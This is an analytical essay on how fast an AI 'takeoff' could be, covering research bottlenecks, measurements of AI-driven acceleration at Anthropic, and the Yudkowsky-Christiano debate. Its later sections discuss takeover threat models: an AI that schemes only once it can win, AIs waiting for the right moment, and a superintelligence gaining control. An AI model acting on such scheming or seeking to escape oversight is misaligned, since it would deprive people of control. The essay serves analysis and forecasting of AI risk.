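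People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: it does more research per unit of computing, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If people must do 10% of the work themselves, nothing can replace that work, and AI does the other 90% instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. If the share falls to 5%, the limit rises to twenty times. Greater efficiency alone therefore cannot push research past the limit, but greater capability raises the limit as AI takes over more of the human tasks.

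A partial acceleration could also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that controls how a chip does its calculations. If a kernel uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the kernel's efficiency. A company could therefore progress quickly through easy optimizations, then soon slow down. Progress could also accelerate in programming and mathematics while most other abilities lagged behind.

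### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most sustained case against a rapid takeoff. Thorstad (2022) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea rested on "implausible growth assumptions". In the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad (2024) called them "undersupported", a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

Thorstad argues in part that ideas get harder to find. He also disputes Bostrom's assumption in Box 4 that recalcitrance falls as the system improves. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper, he infers from the historical record that recalcitrance has been rising, because computers' power has grown exponentially for fifty years while their performance at most tasks has grown much more slowly.

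Thorstad is right that Bostrom didn't establish that recalcitrance falls, which Box 4 depends on. But the argument from slow growth in performance has the same weakness as Felten's argument about chess ratings, because whether the growth is slow depends on the unit used to measure performance.

His evidence that ideas get harder to find also proves less than it seems to, because ideas can get harder to find even when r is above 1, the threshold for an explosion. In the best-known example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, or a little over four doublings of effort. In the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty-one times, so r was about 5. Ideas about chips did become much harder to find, but an r of 5 would have been more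 than enough for an explosion if chips could have done all the research on chips. They couldn't, and new chips also require new factories.

Thorstad disputed the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. A later defence, *Rebooting the singularity*, starts from a weaker hypothesis, "a period of rapid technological progress" after AI becomes able to contribute to AI research. Progress that doubled or tripled for a few years would fit the weaker hypothesis but not the claim Thorstad disputed, so he and his critic could both be right. The measurements from inside AI companies so far are mainly evidence about the weaker hypothesis.

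### More code and faster research

The only randomized evidence comes from early 2025, when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but according to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, it had slowed them down by about 20%. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is dated, and METR could no longer repeat this kind of trial because so many developers now insist on using AI. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

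Companies often rely on such estimates. Staff at Anthropic reported a median fourfold gain in output in March 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The survey had too few respondents and imprecise questions, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Small samples are common in this area. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes an Anthropic survey in which one of 18 researchers thought a new model could replace an entry-level research scientist.

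Code is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. *递归自我改进* (2026), a technical survey on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网, reports that AI writes more than 75% of the code Google puts into use. But people were still closely involved in most of Google's code changes, since only 11.9% involved little human interaction.

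Kwa supposed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps only with coding. In the standard economic model, writing eight times as much code then multiplies their total research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The result changes little with how easily coding and other work substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. Researchers then have much more time for other work, and their output rises 2.75-fold. If the two are good substitutes, researchers code almost all day, so AI need only have made coding about four times as fast, and researchers' output rises about threefold.

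Kwa lowered his central estimate to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and because people now write many programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. In METR's trial, programmers produced between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the figure at Anthropic is 1.8, and AI helps less with the most important code, the gain falls to about twofold.

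AI progress depends on chips as well as researchers' output, so a 2.5-fold gain in output speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Kwa used a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. A 2.8-fold gain in output then raises the pace by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the pace takes a gain of about 3.5-fold. An eightfold increase in code can therefore be consistent with less than a doubling of the pace of progress.

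### How fast models are improving

In November 2026, METR published a more direct measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

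This is the best available measurement of AI progress inside a laboratory, but it has several weaknesses. The index covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that reasonable changes to the analysis produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

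The measurement shows that progress sped up, but it doesn't show why. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread. Anthropic's acceleration might have come from a change in training that OpenAI had made a year earlier. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced training that rewards models for reasoning through problems step by step. Nobody credited that acceleration to AI assistants, which weren't good enough yet.

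This explains why each company sped up once and why the combined estimate is only 1.4. It also fits Anthropic's own account. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Anthropic credited the rapid gains of its Mythos Preview model, one of its largest jumps, to human efforts. But the late-training explanation explains the start of the acceleration better than its continuation a year later, and METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not. AI probably now accounts for a good part of the acceleration, but the 80% figure is an informed guess.

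Anthropic's own statements had been slightly more cautious. Its public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as large but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly have exceeded it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy recognizes a dramatic acceleration at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

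Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that a doubled pace of AI progress means researchers are working about ten times as fast. Training compute is growing no faster, so software must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers and experiments matter equally to software progress, researchers' speed must have risen by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

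Each step is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the model. Under the rule of thumb Kwa used, a pace of 1.9 would require researchers to be only about 3.2 times as productive. The staff's reports are weak support for Cotra's higher number because programmers judged their own speed so badly in 2025. The evidence that models are improving about twice as fast is therefore much better than the evidence for a tenfold gain in researchers' speed.

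### Forecasts from the acceleration

The measured speedup surprised several forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much research its models do, and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

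Most of these revisions concern the start date. If AI can take over AI research in 2027 instead of 2030, a takeoff may begin three years sooner, but it need not be shorter. Cotra's extrapolation does concern duration. If faster progress keeps producing better AI, which speeds up progress further, extending the trend gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it assumes that neither chips nor human judgement becomes a bottleneck. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

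In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden forecast a takeoff that starts when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They estimate that software would immediately improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. After that, r determines whether the pace rises or falls. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress will fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten will.

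The formula from the wider family in Box 4 converts these numbers into durations. Suppose efficiency had been tripling every year before automation, and r is 1, so that growth after automation is exponential. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would take 6.3 years at the old pace. After automation, it would take three years with a twofold speedup, about nine months with Davidson and Houlden's median speedup, and ten weeks with a 32-fold speedup. If r were 0.825, as in computer chess, the three times after automation would each be about 60% longer, assuming λ = 0.6 as in the earlier example.

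All of these are moderate takeoffs by Bostrom's classification. A takeoff of less than a week would require either a speedup of more than 300-fold, far outside Davidson and Houlden's range, or an r that stays well above 1 for a long time. One large gap in the calculation is that it treats a thousandfold gain in efficiency as a complete takeoff, when a thousand times as many AI researchers might still fall short of strong superintelligence.

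### Whether AI has passed the crossover

On METR's central figures, Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. That makes AI responsible for 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38% of current progress, which is below the 50% that would mark the crossover. At 2.8 times, the top of METR's interval, AI's share would be 51%.

Counting only researchers' output gives a different answer. If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, 60% of what they now produce depends on it, and if Cotra is right the share is 90%. By this measure AI has already passed the crossover. But the measure is too generous to AI, because it leaves out the chips people buy and the choices they still make about what to work on. If Anthropic removed its AI systems tomorrow, its research would slow down a great deal, but it would probably come close to stopping if the company removed its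 people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* found in November 2026 that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

A stricter measure is whether an improved system becomes better at making the next improvement. 虎嗅网 describes several systems that come close to meeting it. AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and found seven improvements to itself. ELITE raised its score on a programming test from 60.0% to 85.6%. Both changed only the software around a language model. In a third experiment, a medium-sized model edited its own internal parameters and improved for eight rounds in a row, gaining 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. 虎嗅网 concludes that nobody has yet achieved the full loop of self-improvement.

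So AI has probably passed the crossover in producing code, and perhaps in research labour, but not in driving its own improvement overall. With AI's share near 40% and rising, it could pass the overall crossover within a year or two.

Of the three kinds of evidence, only the surveys favour a slow takeoff. If Bostrom and Müller's medians are treated as a single forecast, they give a 10% chance that takeoff lasts less than two years, a 65% chance that it lasts two to thirty years, and a 25% chance that it takes longer or never happens. Estimates of r are compatible with anything from months to decades, but they mostly imply a moderate takeoff when combined with the speedups that forecasters expect from full automation. The acceleration at Anthropic also fits a moderate takeoff best. It has built up over about a year, while AI was still doing less than half the work. That is more gradual than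 the sudden jump Yudkowsky expected, but much faster than decades. A fast takeoff would need a further jump that nobody has yet measured, such as a large gain in ability from a single new idea.

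## How the two authors and the AI safety field used the claim after 2014

If Bostrom's caution about speed mattered in practice, people who accepted it should have acted differently from people who expected a takeoff within weeks. After 2014, AI safety researchers did split over what to work on, partly because they expected different takeoff speeds. But those who expected a slow takeoff often used Paul Christiano's definition, under which a slow takeoff could last about as long as Bostrom's moderate one.

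### What Christiano meant by slow

Christiano, then at OpenAI, published the essay "Takeoff Speeds" in February 2018. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubled over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled in a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

This is very fast by ordinary standards. The world economy takes about 25 years to double. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, nearly twice China's growth rate during its boom decades. If successive doublings took eight, four, two and one years, the economy would be sixteen times as large after fifteen years.

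Grace's research group, AI Impacts, compares Christiano's definition with Bostrom's three classes, and the two don't match. A takeoff of seven years is moderate on Bostrom's scale, where a slow one takes decades or centuries.

The definitions can also disagree because Christiano's measures growth in world output, while Bostrom's measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Suppose ordinary AI doubles world output over four years, and then one system goes from human level to superintelligence in two days. Christiano's definition makes that a slow takeoff and Bostrom's makes it a fast one. Now suppose AI takes twenty years to go from human level to superintelligence, but regulators keep it out of most industries, so it has little effect on the economy until the end. Bostrom's definition makes that a slow takeoff and Christiano's makes it a fast one. Kokotajlo objected to using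 output in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, because people could lose their chance to affect the outcome before growth picked up.

Christiano argued that takeoff would be slow because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually almost as useful. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have raised half as much, trained an AI that could merely transform the world, and made six months of enormous profits. So Christiano expected the world to be in upheaval well before anyone built the most dangerous systems.

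The expected speed of takeoff changes what a safety researcher should do. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, concluded that people who expect a slower takeoff should put less effort into getting every technical detail right in advance and more into being able to steer governments and companies. They would also have time to test AIs slightly below human level. A 2022 post, *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* on AI risk, argues that in a fast takeoff the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so the people already worried about it will do most of the safety research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear earlier in weaker systems. Companies will then have their own reasons to fix the problems their customers notice, and safety researchers can concentrate on the rest.

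### The 2021 discussions

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section, and the two then argued for several hours in an online chat. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) shows that they disagreed even about what to measure. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy caused the rest of the delay, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add little to world output. He thought that only an AI powerful enough to get around the bureaucracy would add much, and that by then it would be too late.

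Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether a slightly worse design has only a slightly smaller effect. Yudkowsky thought such a design often has almost no effect. His examples were that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. He argued that AI developers would find such changes early because they want their systems to be useful.

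Christiano's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, though by less than he thought. Human evolution shows that a fairly small change in design can bring a very wide gain in ability, but not that companies spending billions of dollars to find that change would find it last. Alexander was persuaded that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight.

On self-improvement, Yudkowsky returned to the nuclear reactor, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 give completely different results. He expected an AI that was mediocre at improving itself to appear perhaps a month, or perhaps an hour, before one that was great at it. Christiano replied that AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, rather than when it was already thousands of times faster. He expected AI to take about a year from that point to become twice as useful, and later doublings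 to take less time. He argued that if the final system could explode in a day, some system years earlier could have done it in a month, so the slower explosion would have happened first.

This is a strong argument against a days-long takeoff driven by feedback alone. It doesn't rule out a sudden discovery, which Yudkowsky relied on. He compared the dangerous system to the first aircraft that flew, a prototype built away from where most of the money was going. He didn't accept that anyone could measure the pace of AI research, and asked what would be on the vertical axis of a graph of it.

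But Yudkowsky also said the answer wouldn't change his conclusion. He imagined language models persuading people to support open borders and more housing. World output would then double over four years, and developers would take those same four years to build the AI that ends the world. This scenario met Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but Yudkowsky's response was "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES."

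### How the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought recent progress supported his own view, but they struggled to find a bet that would be settled before the end of the world. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events would surprise his opponents without predicting any in advance.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question in mathematics on which their forecasts differed. Christiano put the chance that an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed scoring the forecasts by how much probability each had given to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if it happened, because he had given it twice the probability. Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if it didn't, because his 92% for that outcome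 was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. This was a small win for Yudkowsky, though there was some doubt about the strict terms of the bet. Both men had thought the result unlikely. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. The bet also tested how soon AI would reach a certain level, which is closer to a question about when takeoff would start than about how fast it would proceed. One commenter suggested that people had conflated late start dates with smooth takeoffs because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

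Other predictions from the same conversation are more informative about the shape of progress. In 2021 Christiano thought coding assistants were still not useful. He expected them to improve steadily, and guessed that the technology behind them might start at under $10 million a year in revenue and then double annually, reaching about $160 million by 2025. By November 2025, Anthropic's coding assistant alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Revenue grew much faster than he guessed, but customers had years of weaker assistants first, as he expected.

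Christiano also predicted that AI would automate AI research gradually, before any catastrophe. When he asked about AI doing all of that research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, though he didn't want to be definite. Christiano's prediction fits better with METR's 2026 finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress while still doing less than half the work. It also fits better with the time models took to cross the range of human ability. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that an AI might do this in about a month, but language models went from unreliable arithmetic in 2020 to olympiad gold in 2025, and humans made most of the improvements. By the standard Yudkowsky set in 2008, this smooth rise counts against him to some degree.

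Christiano changed his mind too, and came to expect a takeoff that was both faster and smoother. In 2018 he put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at 30%. In a later comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised it to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was now on takeoffs that only just met his definition, in which world output almost completes a four-year doubling before growth becomes much faster. He still disagreed with Yudkowsky about extreme jumps, which he put at under 10%.

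### Whether Yudkowsky's later conclusion needs a fast takeoff

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him as writing that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". The alignment problem is how to give an AI goals that its makers would endorse. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly kill everyone, and they called for a worldwide halt.

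In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Clara Collier argued that this certainty requires a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". Collier thought that if AI improves continuously, people will get more than one shot, because they can learn from weaker systems. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a fast takeoff in just two sentences of the introduction and never defend the idea. In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky denied that his arguments depended on a fast takeoff.

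The text mostly supports his denial. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute, pointed out in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares designed their central scenario to avoid the assumption. Its AI, Sable, can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost control. Sable does have some abilities that models lacked in 2025, such as reasoning in long strings of numbers instead of words. AI in Context, comparing the scenario with its own video retelling in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that models could plausibly gain these abilities within a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they could have told the story with thousands of AIs waiting for the right moment, so the scenario doesn't require locality either.

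Harms compared the single shot to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. People may have plenty of experience with spacecraft, but if the one attempt fails, nobody gets another. In the same way, an AI too weak to take over the world can fail without killing everyone, but the first misaligned AI strong enough to take over can't, however long it takes to get from one to the other.

A longer takeoff can give people more practice before that attempt. Suppose the chance of failure would be 95% with no practice, and studying each weaker generation of AI cuts it by a fifth. After ten generations, it is about 10%. If the takeoff leaves time for only one generation, it is 76%. But if people learn so little from each generation that the risk falls by only a fiftieth, it is still 78% after ten. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore works without a fast takeoff only if people learn very little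 about the dangerous system from practicing on weaker ones.

They do believe that, and Harms offered a reason. An AI that can't win has no use for scheming, so the first system to scheme seriously may also be the first that can succeed. Replying to Harms as Clara, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording and said that the book's argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and earlier systems. This is a better objection. A change in how AIs behave could come at the end of a thirty-year takeoff, so the objection isn't about how long takeoff lasts. But without such a change, it is hard to see how Yudkowsky and Soares could be nearly certain rather than very worried.

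Expecting rapid progress isn't enough to reach Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion either. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks AI could bring an enormous acceleration and wants people to slow it down. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he objected that Yudkowsky and Soares were not arguing for a 10% chance of ruin.

Yudkowsky's advice changed far more than his view of takeoff speed did. In 2008 he wanted a capable group to build the first safe AI, and he called any strategy that needed everyone's cooperation hopeless. By 2025 he wanted governments to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, which comes close to requiring everyone's cooperation. He gave up on building a safe AI first mainly because he no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time, though a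 slower takeoff would give governments longer to agree to such a law.

### Garfinkel, Bostrom and gradual progress

In a 2020 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, had already questioned how far the classic case for AI risk depended on suddenness. He thought Yudkowsky and Bostrom had often pictured a "brain in a box", an AI that goes quickly from having little effect on the world to being more capable than everyone else. If progress is smoother, he argued, people will see less serious versions of the same failures first and can correct them. Garfinkel still supported work on AI safety, but he complained that people had changed careers because of arguments that hardly anyone had examined closely.

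His criticism is a little unfair to chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom treated the speed of takeoff as an open question and allowed for takeoffs of months or years. It is fairer to the later chapters, which often read as if that question had been settled. In them, one system usually gets far ahead of everyone else, and the remaining question is what its goals are.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* draws a distinction between continuous progress and slow progress, and Garfinkel's objection depends on it. An AI whose ability doubled every day would improve continuously, but it would improve a thousandfold in ten days, and nobody would have time to correct anything. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compared this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which is also gradual and continuous at every point. The benefit Garfinkel described comes from having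 time between failures, so progress must be slow as well as continuous.

In a footnote to his 2026 timing paper, Bostrom has since allowed for some gradual progress. His new confidence in experiments on nearly finished systems matters more. He could adopt it without deciding how long a takeoff will last, because such experiments require only that people can keep a powerful system from changing for long enough to study it.

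### OpenAI's case for early deployment

OpenAI made the most consequential use of the difference between when takeoff starts and how long it lasts. In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, the company published "Planning for AGI and Beyond", by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, could come soon or late, and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. Many people at the company thought that an early start with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations.

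Altman argued that an early start might make coordination easier and would probably make the takeoff slower, because there would be less of an overhang of computing power. A slow takeoff would give people time to work out safety by experiment and adapt to each new system. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an outside restatement of the company's case, adds that researchers will probably need each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

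Altman's argument depends on the length of a takeoff being uncertain and open to human influence. He could not have made it in the terms Yudkowsky used in 1998, when Yudkowsky predicted that human-level AI would be followed by a takeoff lasting between an hour and a year. The argument relies on a mechanism Bostrom described in 2014, a hardware overhang that grows until human-level software exists. For example, if chips double in power for their price every two years, human-level software that arrives ten years later can use 32 times as much computing power for the same money.

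The argument has a serious weakness because a developer can bring forward the date of human-level AI and the supply of chips together. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Even if chips are busy training today's models, their owner could switch them to a human-level system on the day it appeared, which would remove much of the advantage of starting early. People would still have gained experience from using weaker models, which was always the stronger part of the argument.

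In later statements, OpenAI put more weight on that half. In a 2025 account of its approach to safety, the company said it had once thought of AGI as a single moment when AI would suddenly become able to change the world, and had held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 partly for that reason. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

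In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capability thresholds. This was less of a reversal than it seems, because Altman had written in 2023 that developers might need to slow down at critical moments. But a company wouldn't need the thresholds if it trusted that starting early would make the takeoff slow enough.

### What made the new strategies possible

The turn towards early deployment and learning from weaker systems has two plausible explanations. One is that treating takeoff speed as an open question let people plan for a takeoff slow enough that they could learn during it. The other is that engineers learned from language models that they could release a system, watch it fail and fix it, and that Bostrom's book only gave them words for what they were doing.

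The dates favour the first explanation for the theory. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worked out separate strategies for fast and slow takeoffs in 2014, years before anyone had a useful language model. They already thought a slow takeoff was less vulnerable to a single failure, or to an AI that behaves well until it can win. Christiano published his essay a year before GPT-2 and argued from economics and the history of technology. But he was working with machine learning every day at OpenAI, so engineering may have influenced him in ways the essay doesn't show.

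None of this shows that the book was the cause. Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, so he and Cotton-Barratt could have reached their conclusions from the same conversations that produced *Superintelligence*. Vinge had distinguished soft from hard takeoffs years earlier, and in 2008 Yudkowsky had matched different strategies to gradual and sudden progress. A citation wouldn't prove much either, since someone who had already decided to release a model might cite Bostrom because everyone in the field had read him.

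For OpenAI, the second explanation is stronger, because the company says it changed its mind between GPT-2 and later models. *Superintelligence* had been out for nearly five years when OpenAI held GPT-2 back. If the idea of a gradual takeoff had been enough to change the company's strategy, the change should have come sooner. A third explanation is that OpenAI needed money to train larger models, so it would have had good reason to release them whatever it believed about takeoff speed.

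Records from when the decisions were made would best separate these explanations. If OpenAI's internal documents from 2018 to 2020 showed staff recommending early release because they expected a takeoff to last years, that would favour the open variable. If staff recommended it only after watching customers use and misuse GPT-3, the language model OpenAI began selling access to in 2020, that would favour experience. Decisions in which safety and profit conflicted would help test the third explanation. It would also help to know what people did when their estimates changed. Someone whose strategy depends on takeoff speed should change that strategy after moving from 20% to 80% confidence in a takeoff of weeks, even if no new model has come out.

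The public record has only a few cases of this kind, and they don't suggest that conclusions or advice depended much on the estimate of takeoff speed. Yudkowsky accepted a four-year doubling for the sake of argument and kept his conclusion. Bostrom changed his advice about experiments without committing to a slow takeoff.
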